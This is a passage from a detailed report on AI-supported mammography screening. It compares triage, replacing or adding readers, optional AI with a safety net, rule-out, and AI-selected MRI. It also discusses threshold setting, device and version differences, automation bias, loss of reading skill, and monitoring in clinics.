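The women in MASAI were due for their next screening by about the end of 2024, so the mammograms that could narrow this range should already exist. The researchers have not published results from that round. In January 2026, Kristina Lång told Allegretto that the team planned to study that round and the longer-term effect on advanced cancers. Sánchez lists no analysis of the round in a review published in October 2026.

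If the extra cancers are all earlier diagnoses, the AI-supported group should have fewer cancers later, because radiologists have already found some that would have appeared then. Suppose the next round would normally find about 260 cancers in each group. If all 65 extra cancers would have turned up by then, the AI-supported group would have only about 195. A trial of this size would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting this difference. If only half would have turned up, the chance drops to about 30%, and the researchers would need several rounds to detect the difference. These figures assume that every woman comes back and that radiologists read both groups' mammograms in the same way. If radiologists used AI again for the AI-supported group alone, they would find new cancers early in that group, which would partly hide the shortfall.

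If the extra cancers are overdiagnoses that only AI-supported reading causes, there will be no shortfall and the gap of 65 will remain. The gap would grow if AI-supported reading continued to find harmless cancers each time the same women were screened.

Ordinary reading might also find the same harmless cancers one or two rounds later. The two groups' totals would then converge, just as they would with useful early detection, even though none of those women needed a diagnosis. Convergence would show that AI support does not increase the number of overdiagnosed women, but some of them could still become patients several years sooner. A gap that lasted through the first few rounds would also be ambiguous, because some luminal A cancers take a very long time to become apparent.

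The number of large and advanced cancers would be better evidence, since finding harmless tumours cannot reduce it. But these cancers are uncommon. If another round of the same size had about 96 T2+ cancers per group, as in the control group so far, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if the reduction were more than a third. Detecting a 15% reduction, the difference seen so far, would take about six times as many cancers, which would require many more years of follow-up or pooled results from several trials.

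## Choosing how AI and radiologists share the reading

In MASAI, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination. Other studies have combined software and radiologists differently, mainly in what happens automatically after the software rates a mammogram. A high rating can send the case to a consensus meeting, trigger a warning to a radiologist who is about to clear it, or lead to an offer of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A low rating can clear the woman without anyone looking at her images.

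The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* sorts 13 publications into three groups: AI as an independent second reader, AI triage, and AI that only marks the images. Several of the studies, including a Danish one with 114,421 examinations, are simulations on stored mammograms. When the software flags a stored mammogram that radiologists had cleared, nobody called the woman back at the time, so what further tests would have shown is unknown. Prospective studies avoid this problem because radiologists act on the software's output during screening.

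### AI in place of the second radiologist

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports ScreenTrustCAD, a study of whether software could do the second reading. It ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and Insight MMG, software from the South Korean company Lunit, each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women. Neither radiologist could see the other's assessment or the software's. If any of the three assessments was abnormal, two radiologists discussed the case at a consensus meeting, where they could see the software's score and marks, and decided whether to recall the woman.

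The researchers did not randomise the women. Every mammogram had all three readings, so they could work out what any combination of readers would have found by counting the cancers that at least one reader in that combination had flagged.

| Readers | Cancers found | Ratio to two radiologists (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two radiologists | 250 | – |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) |
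| AI alone | 246 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.11) |

The software flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist flagged (269 − 250), and the second radiologist flagged 8 that the first radiologist and the software both missed (269 − 261). Replacing the second radiologist with the software would therefore have gained 19 cancers and lost 8. Recalls would have fallen by 4%, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists would have done half as many readings before the consensus meeting, a slightly larger reduction than MASAI's triage achieved.

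A paired design removes differences between women, but it can't show how radiologists would behave under the new arrangement. In the study, a radiologist who overlooked a cancer had a colleague and the software as backup. Without the colleague, the remaining radiologist might read more carefully or rely more on the software. The radiologists at the meetings also saw the software's marks in every case, including those that only a colleague had flagged, so even the result for two radiologists reflects some help from AI.

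Like other paired studies, ScreenTrustCAD cannot compare interval cancers between the arrangements. Dembrower and colleagues also did not check for cancer in women whose readings were all normal, so they could compare how many cancers each arrangement found but could not calculate sensitivity.

The result may not apply to every clinic. The researchers excluded women with breast implants or a history of breast cancer, and their eleven radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience. A clinic with less experienced radiologists could lose more accuracy by dropping a reader.

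### AI as a third reader

A programme can also keep both radiologists and add the software. In ScreenTrustCAD, this would have found 8% more cancers than two radiologists alone. Lehnen and colleagues tested the same approach on 15,356 women in a German screening unit, using the same algorithm as MASAI. Every examination with an AI score of 10 went to the consensus meeting, regardless of the two radiologists' assessments.

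| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI | One radiologist and AI (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 | 110 |
| Cases at consensus meetings | 1,403 | 2,264 | 1,848 |
| Recalls | 689 | 838 | 704 |

The third reader found ten more cancers but added 861 cases to discuss and 149 recalls, or about 15 recalls for each extra cancer. In MASAI, there was roughly one extra recall per extra cancer. A third reader can only add cases to the meeting, whereas triage also removes a human reader and some of that reader's false positives.

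The meetings add noticeably to the workload. In the German unit, three doctors attended each one. If each attendance counts as a reading, adding AI raised the total number of readings by about 7%, and replacing one radiologist with AI would have lowered it by about 40% rather than 50%.

All nine of the invasive cancers that only the software flagged were of the slow-growing luminal A type, which again raises the question of overdiagnosis. The software scored 13 cancers below 10, including 4 of the 12 triple-negative ones, which tend to be aggressive. Three of those four had scores of 2, 6 and 7, so under MASAI's triage rule a single radiologist would have read them without the software's marks.

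The study is more reassuring about lobular cancers, which AI-supported screening found slightly less often than double reading in MASAI. The software flagged 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers, while the average radiologist flagged 7. This makes it more likely that the shortfall in MASAI was due to chance.

Lehnen and colleagues did not randomise the women or count interval cancers. They report a sensitivity of 100% for triple reading because they counted only cancers that at least one of the three readers had flagged. The study was also small, and the difference between double reading and the calculated result for one radiologist with AI was not statistically significant.

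### AI for radiologists who choose to use it

In PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists decided for each examination whether to use AI. The study covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It included 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, so it represents ordinary practice far better than MASAI, in which 16 radiologists at one unit read images from one machine model.

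The software came from the Berlin company Vara, which employed some of the researchers. It tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. MASAI instructed radiologists to look at the marks last, but they could ignore the instruction. Vara's software enforced this order by showing the marks only after the radiologist had made a judgement.

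The alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. The radiologists accepted it for 1,077 women, recalled 541 of them and found 204 cancers, about one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would have been missed without the alert. That may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them independently. The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and follow-up should show how many of those women had cancer.

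The way PRAIM grouped examinations biased its comparison. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists reported it in the AI viewer. Some radiologists used that viewer to report the examinations tagged "normal", then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. This put more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers discovered this during the study and had to replace their planned analysis.

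The researchers used overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated the probability that its pair of radiologists would use the AI viewer, given the software's tag. They then weighted each examination read with AI by its probability of being read without AI, and each control examination by its probability of being read with AI. The result therefore depends mostly on examinations that could easily have been read with or without AI, and pairs who nearly always or hardly ever used AI contribute little.

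| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

The weighting more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a sizeable rise in recalls into a slight fall. Such a correction was necessary, but the main results depend on it. The researchers checked it by analysing a sham intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%, which they take to mean that no bias remained. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so the check could not rule out a bias more than half as large as the effect they report.

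In situ cancers made up more than half of the weighted increase, rising from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. In MASAI, less than a third of the extra cancers were in situ. PRAIM therefore gives more reason than MASAI to worry about overdiagnosis, and its 2025 report has no data on interval cancers that might ease that worry. Eisemann and colleagues call for "urgent efforts" to bring AI into screening guidelines, but the detection figures alone don't justify that urgency.

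PRAIM removed no readings, but it measured how long they took, which MASAI did not. In the AI viewer, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. The researchers could not time the control group, so nobody knows how much of the difference came from seeing the tag and how much from easier images.

### Examinations that no radiologist reads

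Dropping one of the two readers saves at most half of the readings. To save more, a programme has to let the software clear some examinations without a radiologist reading them, which researchers call "rule-out".

*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the mathematics of this choice. In a rule-in arrangement, a case counts as positive if either the software or the radiologist marks it positive, so the software can only increase the number of cancers detected. In a rule-out arrangement, the radiologist never sees the cases that the software marks negative, so the software can only reduce that number.

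In rule-out, the software decides alone which examinations to clear. For a given accuracy of software and radiologist, this provably works better the more closely their scores agree among women with cancer, because a cancer the software clears is then more likely to be one the radiologist would also have missed. Among women without cancer, rule-out works better when the two agree less, because the software then clears some of the women whom the radiologist would have recalled unnecessarily. For rule-in, both effects are reversed. A program that is good at finding cancers radiologists overlook is therefore a good extra reader, but that independence makes it less suited to rule-out.

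In ScreenTrustCAD, the two radiologists flagged 250 cancers and the software flagged 227 of those. If the software had cleared every examination it did not flag, 23 of the 250 (9%) would have gone undetected. Its cut-off was meant for an extra reader, and rule-out needs a much more cautious cut-off. Vara's software uses separate models for the two tasks, one tuned to miss very few cancers and the other to raise few false alarms.

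Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the 56.7% of examinations tagged "normal". The weighted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15.0% lower. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women with "normal" tags and found cancer in 20 of them. Leaving those examinations to the software would have missed 20 of 1,679 cancers and spared 1,885 women a false positive.

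The loss could be somewhat larger than 20, because radiologists who see a "normal" tag may look less carefully. Radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had rated normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. At that rate, the loss would have been about 36 cancers, or 2% of those found. The difference between the groups is only slightly larger than chance would easily produce, and it may come from which radiologists chose the AI viewer. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women rated normal than those in the control group did, which doesn't fit the idea that they trusted the tag too much.

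Removing 57% of readings would cut reading time by only about 43%, because tagged examinations are quicker to read, at 39 seconds each compared with 67 for any other.

A Norwegian study suggests that AI could reduce radiologists' reading even more. Moshina and colleagues applied AI to 30,724 stored tomosynthesis examinations, as described by Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. Sending only the high-risk examinations on for further reading could have cut radiologists' readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. A reduction that large requires the software alone to clear a large share of examinations.

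All of these figures are calculations, because radiologists had read every examination. They also cannot be used to work out how many extra interval cancers rule-out would cause, because a cancer that a radiologist found in a "normal" examination might have caused symptoms within months or none for years.

In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so removing a reader means that no human sees the image. A European programme with double reading can remove one reader and keep the other. Mastrianni and colleagues therefore expect prospective studies of rule-out to be easier in countries with double reading.

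Women also prefer some of these arrangements to others. According to *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, which also reviews surveys from other countries, women in Norway preferred one radiologist with AI, and Dutch women did not support AI reading without a radiologist. British women were most in favour of using AI as an aid or to replace one reader, and least in favour of using it for triage. They neither approved nor rejected replacing radiologists entirely. Most of the Serbian women in the study thought that only radiologists should read mammograms.

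### MRI after a normal mammogram

MRI can find tumours that do not show on a mammogram, but it costs too much to offer to everyone. Researchers at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm therefore used AI to choose which women to offer it to, after radiologists had cleared their mammograms.

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, ScreenTrustMRI. The software, AISmartDensity, gives each woman a score that combines estimates of her underlying risk of breast cancer and the chance that her breast tissue hides a tumour with any suspicious signs in the images. The researchers invited women with a normal mammogram and a score in roughly the top 7%. About a third, 1,315 women, accepted. The researchers randomly assigned 663 to MRI and 652 to ordinary screening only, but 104 of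 those assigned to MRI did not have the scan.

The 559 scans led to 36 cancer diagnoses, or 64 per 1,000 scans. The Dutch DENSE trial, which selected women by breast density alone, found 16.5 per 1,000. Doctors followed up suspicious findings in 95 of the 559 women and took biopsies from 71.

The final result appeared in The Lancet on 30 November 2026. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group, a more than fivefold difference. The term covers any of three events within 27 months of the initial screening:

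- an interval cancer
- an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm
- a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes.

With about 650 women in each group, those rates correspond to roughly 3 women in one group and 17 in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval from these counts runs from a 1.6-fold to an 18-fold difference. The benefit is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the fivefold figure is imprecise.

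The count apparently leaves out cancers that the extra scan found. In the 2024 report, three of those cancers had spread to lymph nodes and about a quarter measured 17 mm or more. These alone would exceed the three or so failures in the MRI group. The outcome therefore mostly measures whether a cancer was found late, not how large it was when found. Interval cancers account for most of the difference, with 19.4 fewer per 1,000 women.

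The 82% reduction in failures with MRI is not directly comparable with the 12% reduction in MASAI. Gommers and colleagues counted only interval cancers, among all women who came for screening, and the rate with ordinary reading was 1.76 per 1,000. ScreenTrustMRI used a broader outcome in a small, high-risk group whose rate without MRI was about 15 times as high. It also tested MRI rather than AI. The software had scored the women in both groups and random assignment determined who had the scan, so the 82% reduction is the effect of MRI on women selected by AI. The trial did not compare AI with another way of selecting them.

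The benefits of MRI and AI-supported reading can be roughly compared per 1,000 women. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the software rated 7.6% of women with normal mammograms as high-risk. Of 1,000 women with normal mammograms, 76 would therefore be offered MRI, and about 26 would accept if acceptance matched the trial. Scanning those 26 would prevent about 0.5 interval cancers, or 1.5 if all 76 accepted. In MASAI, the difference in interval cancers was 0.2 per 1,000, and could have been zero. MRI thus probably prevents more interval cancers across a whole programme, but it takes about 43 scans to prevent each one and saves radiologists no time. Many late diagnoses would also remain, because women with lower scores still had just under 3 early detection failures per 1,000 and far outnumber the high-risk group.

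The women knew whether they had been scanned, which could have exaggerated the benefit. Those who were not scanned presumably knew they had been invited because of a high score, and may therefore have seen a doctor sooner. The MASAI researchers avoided this bias by not telling women which group they were in.

The scans may also have led to overdiagnosis. They found 36 cancers, but the MRI group had only about 13 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other cancers would have appeared at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Gudmundsson notes that the effect on deaths and the cost-effectiveness remain unknown, and that the software is a research tool not approved for clinical use.

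A clinic could combine MRI with AI-supported reading, but the combined benefit might be smaller than the sum of the two. Because AISmartDensity checks mammograms for suspicious signs, some of the cancers found by MRI may have been visible on the mammogram, and radiologists who already had AI support might have found some of those at the first reading. Salim and colleagues suggest that radiologists could re-read the mammograms of high-scoring women as a cheaper alternative to MRI.

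### Gains and costs

For a programme short of radiologists, the realistic choice is between MASAI's triage and replacing one reader with AI. Triage has stronger evidence because MASAI randomised women and counted interval cancers. Replacing a reader has one advantage in principle, which is that radiologists meet to discuss every case the software flags, whereas in MASAI they could dismiss a high score without a meeting.

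The gains in detection, 29% in MASAI and 4% in ScreenTrustCAD, do not prove that triage finds more cancers than ScreenTrustCAD's approach. The studies used different software and cut-offs, and MASAI's confidence interval starts at 9%, where ScreenTrustCAD's ends. A programme that has enough radiologists and wants to find more cancers could try PRAIM's safety net before adding a third reader, since the safety net appears to add far fewer recalls. However, radiologists' own choices distorted the comparison behind this suggestion.

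The table compares each arrangement with ordinary double reading, except for MRI, where the comparison is with high-risk women who were not assigned to a scan.

| Arrangement and study | Design and number of women | Cancers found | Recalls | Radiologists' work | Interval cancers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI triage to one or two readers (MASAI) | Randomised, 105,915 | +29% | +8%, not significant | 44% fewer readings | 12% fewer, not significant |
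| AI replaces one reader (ScreenTrustCAD) | Paired, 55,581 | +4% | −4% | Half the readings before meetings | Design cannot compare them |
| AI as third reader (Lehnen and colleagues) | Paired, 15,356 | +10% | +22% | About 7% more readings | Not counted |
| Optional AI with safety net (PRAIM) | Observational, 461,818 | +18% | −2.5%, not significant | No readings removed | Not yet counted |
| AI alone clears "normal" examinations (PRAIM) | Calculated from the same women | +17% | −15% | 57% fewer readings, about 43% less time | Not yet counted |
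| MRI for women AI rates as high-risk (ScreenTrustMRI) | Randomised, 1,315 | 64 per 1,000 scans | Follow-up of findings in 17% of scans | Adds MRI scans and their reading | 19 fewer per 1,000 high-risk women |

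## Setting the threshold and catching errors after installation

A clinic that buys the software tested in MASAI may get different results from the trial's. MASAI tested one version of Transpara on images from one model of machine, with radiologists told to look at the software's marks last. Another clinic has to find out how the software sorts the clinic's own images, and keep checking, because software, machines and reading habits change.

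### How many examinations should get a second reader?

The MASAI researchers used the manufacturer's cut-off for a score of 10, which selected 7.2% of women instead of the expected 10%. Norwegian data suggest how much such a difference matters. *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation of 122 969 Mammography Examinations* evaluated version 1.7 of Transpara on examinations that two radiologists had already read without AI. The top 10.1% of scores included 86.8% of the 752 screen-detected cancers, the top 8.8% included 85.1% and the top 5.8% included 80.1%. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the top 3.2% in the same examinations included 74%.

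Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and have cancer at the Norwegian rate, so that double reading would find about 612 cancers. The table gives estimated results for different cut-offs, interpolated from the published figures. The estimates leave out consensus meetings and examinations without a score.

| Share read twice | Second readings | Reduction in readings | Cancers left to a single reader | Of these, probably missed |
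| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5,000 | 47.5% | 134 | 29 |
| 7% | 7,000 | 46.5% | 110 | 24 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 45% | 81 | 18 |
| 32% (scores 8 to 10) | 32,000 | 34% | 27 | 5 |

The estimates of missed cancers are based on how often the Norwegian radiologists disagreed. Only one of the two radiologists had flagged 45 of the 99 cancers with scores below 10. A radiologist reading alone would miss about half of those 45, or 23% of the 99. MASAI's single readers should have done better than this at scores of 8 and 9, where they had marks to help them.

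The example fits MASAI well. With 7% of examinations read twice, that group contains 82% of the cancers, and single readers would find another 14%. The examinations read twice would then contain 82 / 96, or 85%, of the cancers found, the share Lång and colleagues reported.

Going from 5% to 10% adds 5,000 readings and prevents about ten missed cancers, or roughly 500 readings for each. Going on to 32% takes about 1,600 readings for each further cancer. The European Commission panel estimates that reading everything twice takes about 2,700 readings per extra cancer. A clinic that is at 5% by accident should therefore correct it, but going far above 10% makes sense only if it has radiologists to spare. As *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out, the operator sets the workload saving by choosing the cut-off, so MASAI's 44% is not a fixed property of the software.

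### The same cut-off on different machines

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three machine models. On the system's scale of 0 to 100, the median score was 10 for Siemens, 8 for GE and 3 for Philips. With one cut-off for all three, the software flagged about 23% of the Siemens and GE examinations but 5% of the Philips ones. It did not flag 12 of the 33 screen-detected cancers on Philips images, compared with 4 of 82 on the others. If a clinic used a single cut-off for triage, the machine that took a woman's images would partly determine whether a second reader checked them.

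Separate cut-offs for each machine reduced the share of examinations flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the software still failed to flag 8 of the 33 cancers on Philips images. Blum and colleagues chose and tested these cut-offs on the same mammograms, so the results on new images would probably be slightly worse. They conclude that a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines.

Replacing a mammography machine can cause the same problem. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software at two London screening services without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set the cut-offs using images from about 2016. On new images from the winter of 2023–24, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled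 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers reset the cut-offs, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The target was a gap of no more than two percentage points, but the software's rate at the second service was still more than five points above the human reader's. A newer model of machine was probably part of the cause. In the older data, the software recalled 10.9% of the women imaged on that model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

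The remedy is to run the software on recent local examinations from each machine before using it. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 examinations from each centre to choose the cut-off, and said it would do the same before any clinical use in the English programme. That sample is large enough to set the share of examinations read twice. If the true share is 7%, the estimate will usually fall between 6.5% and 7.5%. But the sample would contain only about 61 screen-detected cancers, so the estimated share of cancers above the cut-off could easily be ten percentage points off.

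Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose calculating an upper limit for the cancer rate among examinations that the software sets aside. Their proposal is for examinations that no radiologist reads, but the calculation also works for those with one reader. At the Norwegian rates, a sample of 10,000 would include about 9,000 examinations with scores below 10, of which about 17 would be from women with a screen-detected or interval cancer. The 99% upper limit would be 3.3 cancers per 1,000, compared with a true rate of 1.9. A local test of this size can therefore rule out a very large loss of accuracy but not a moderate one.

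Such losses are hard to interpret even with more data. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* reports that 94.8% of screen-detected cancers in Stavanger had a score of 10, but only 85.6% in Bergen. Under MASAI's rule, about 5% of the cancers in Stavanger and 14% in Bergen would have gone to only one radiologist. The software may work less well in Bergen, or the radiologists there may find more of the subtle cancers that it scores low.

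### When the manufacturer updates the software

Transpara 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before MASAI's final result appeared. A clinic that adopts the method now will probably use a later version than the trial did. In 2026, Larsen and colleagues compared the two versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations.

| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
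| --- | --- | --- |
| All examinations | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
| Screen-detected cancers | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| False positives in ordinary double reading | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |

The new version is clearly better for triage. Under MASAI's rule, it would reduce the number of these cancers left to a single reader from 95 to 48, with only about 640 more second readings.

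Larsen and colleagues suggest that the new version might raise cancer detection beyond what MASAI found. That is possible, but radiologists had already found all 737 screen-detected cancers without AI. Giving more of these cancers a score of 10 makes a programme less likely to miss them when it drops the second reader. To find cancers that two radiologists overlook, the software would have to do better on interval cancers, and the new version did not. MASAI's non-inferiority result therefore probably holds for version 2.1, but there is little reason to expect a larger fall in interval cancers.

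Nearly the same number of interval cancers scored 10 with both versions, but 23 rose to that score with the new version and 24 fell below it. Eleven screen-detected cancers also fell below 10, including three that both radiologists had rated as at least moderately suspicious. An update can thus lower the score of a cancer that is fairly easy to see.

The new version also gave a score of 10 to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. If radiologists recall more readily when they see a 10, false positives could rise.

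After an update, a clinic needs to check any cut-off it has set itself. The MASAI researchers based their 10H cut-off of 9.8 on scores from version 1.7, and the same number could select a different share of women with version 2.1. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies, attributes some of the variation in error rates at a given Transpara cut-off to differences between versions.

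A clinic can test an update by running both versions on the same stored examinations. This requires far fewer cancers than measuring accuracy from scratch, because only examinations whose scores cross the cut-off affect the comparison. The Norwegian figures imply that among 300 stored screen-detected cancers, about 24 would rise to a score of 10 and four or five would fall below it. That would be enough to show that the new version is better for triage. The clinic needs to be able to postpone the update until it has done the test.

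### When the software is wrong

Even with the right cut-off, the software will give some cancers a low score and mark many harmless spots. The method relies on radiologists to correct these errors, but automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement) makes that harder.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

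| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. It doesn't show how much harm to expect in practice. It compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the difference comes from the benefit of right suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient depended on the answers.

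A smaller experiment bears more directly on the main danger in triage, a cancer that the software does not flag. Ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so Sánchez treats the result as a signal rather than proof.

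The MASAI results give a faint hint of the same effect. At scores of 1 to 7, where radiologists saw a low score and had no marks, they found 6 cancers among 30,464 women, or 0.20 per 1,000. Two radiologists without AI had found 0.40 per 1,000 in the Norwegian examinations that version 1.7 later scored 1 to 7. At scores of 8 and 9, where marks were available, the MASAI radiologists found 4.7 per 1,000 and the Norwegian radiologists found 2.5.

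This pattern would be expected if the scores made radiologists look less carefully at some examinations and more carefully at others. But six cancers are so few that the shortfall could be due to chance. The Norwegian women were also older, and their examinations had two readers. Fewer women than expected scored 10 in MASAI, so some of its cancers that scored 8 or 9 would probably have scored 10 in Norway.

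Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, recommend training, standard reading routines and AI that explains its output. The evidence for training and explanations is weak. Sánchez cites a trial of 44 doctors in which wrong advice from a language model worsened their reasoning, even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Explanations can make radiologists trust the software more without helping them tell when it is wrong. Reading the images before switching on the AI's marks, as in MASAI, is a sensible routine, but MASAI did not compare it with any other order.

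Radiologists can also learn what typical false alarms look like. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed 120 mammograms from women who remained free of cancer, all of which two AI models had both placed in their top 5%. In about 70% of these false alarms, the models had marked only calcifications, compared with 25% of the cancers in the top 5%. Masses with spikes radiating from their edges made up 29% of the cancers and none of the false alarms.

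The reviewers judged 93% of the false alarms to be negative when they could compare them with earlier mammograms, but only 58% when they could not. False alarms in practice will be harder to dismiss than these, because Martiniussen and colleagues selected only mammograms that both original radiologists had cleared.

Too much distrust is also a risk. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject the software's output. The MASAI radiologists cleared about 60% of the women with a 10H label. If a clinic trained its radiologists only to be sceptical, it could lose the extra detection that AI support provides.

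### The precedent of computer-aided detection

*Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots, came to be used for more than 70% of screening examinations in the United States. Yet the 2007 evaluation by Joshua Fenton and colleagues had found that clinics became less accurate after introducing it, with no increase in invasive cancers detected. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth.

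A much larger evaluation followed in 2015, with 271 radiologists at 66 facilities and more than 300,000 women. It found no benefit from the software, and sensitivity was lower when radiologists used it. The lower sensitivity fits the British experiment, in which readers overlooked more of the cancers that had no prompt.

Current software is far more accurate, and the MASAI randomised trial has tested it within ordinary screening. But the older software shows how long an ineffective or harmful method can stay in use. Radiologists read millions of mammograms with it during the eight years between the two evaluations.

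### Losing the skill to read alone

Radiologists who always have AI support might become worse at reading without it. This would matter whenever the software failed or gave a cancer a low score. Sánchez found only one study that had measured such a loss directly, and it was about colonoscopy. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some or all of the drop.

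No comparable study of mammography exists, but MASAI's control group offers a rough check because the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups. In the control group, they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women during the part of the trial covered by the first report and 4.6 per 1,000 afterwards. Chance could easily produce a fall of this size, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 32% lower to 21% higher.

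Even a clear result might not hold at other clinics, because the MASAI radiologists regularly read without AI, which probably helped them keep the skill. A clinic that would otherwise use AI for every examination may want to keep some sessions without it to preserve and measure that skill.

### What a clinic can notice, and when

Radiologists can't easily notice when software becomes less accurate, because they see one examination at a time. Sánchez gives the example of a sepsis-detection model that hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone evaluated it independently. It turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. A clinic therefore has to keep counts across many examinations, and it can detect a problem much sooner with some counts than with others.

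The table is for a clinic that screens 30,000 women a year. The clinic's rates are like those in MASAI's AI-supported group, except for the interval cancer rate, which is 1.7 per 1,000 and comes from the Norwegian examinations. The table shows how much each count varies by chance and how large a change must be for the clinic to have about an 80% chance of noticing it.

| Measure | Expected number | Usual range | Change a clinic would probably notice |
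| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examinations without a score, in a week | 4 | 1 to 9 | Three times as many |
| Examinations with a score of 10, in a month | 175 | 150 to 200 | About 20% |
| Recalls, in three months | 158 | 133 to 182 | About 20% |
| Screen-detected cancers, in a year | 192 | 165 to 219 | About 20% |
| Interval cancers, from a year's screening | 51 | 37 to 65 | About 40% |

A daily count of missing AI scores gives the quickest warning of a fault. In GEMINI, a Scottish study reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an old coding error ended the mammographers' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 29.1% of women never reached the AI. The software also did not read 10.4% of the examinations it received, because they met its exclusion criteria. In a clinic using MASAI's triage, all of these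 women would need two readers, and the reduction in readings would fall from about 46% to about 30%.

Problems appear next in the distribution of scores, which a clinic can check without follow-up and separately for each machine. A new machine or a software update that moved the share of top scores from 7% to 10% would stand out within a few weeks. Recalls can also reveal a large error quickly, as they did in London. Smaller changes take longer to find, and Kelly and colleagues warn that week-to-week variation in the women who attend makes drift hard to detect. They considered their own eight weeks of observation too short.

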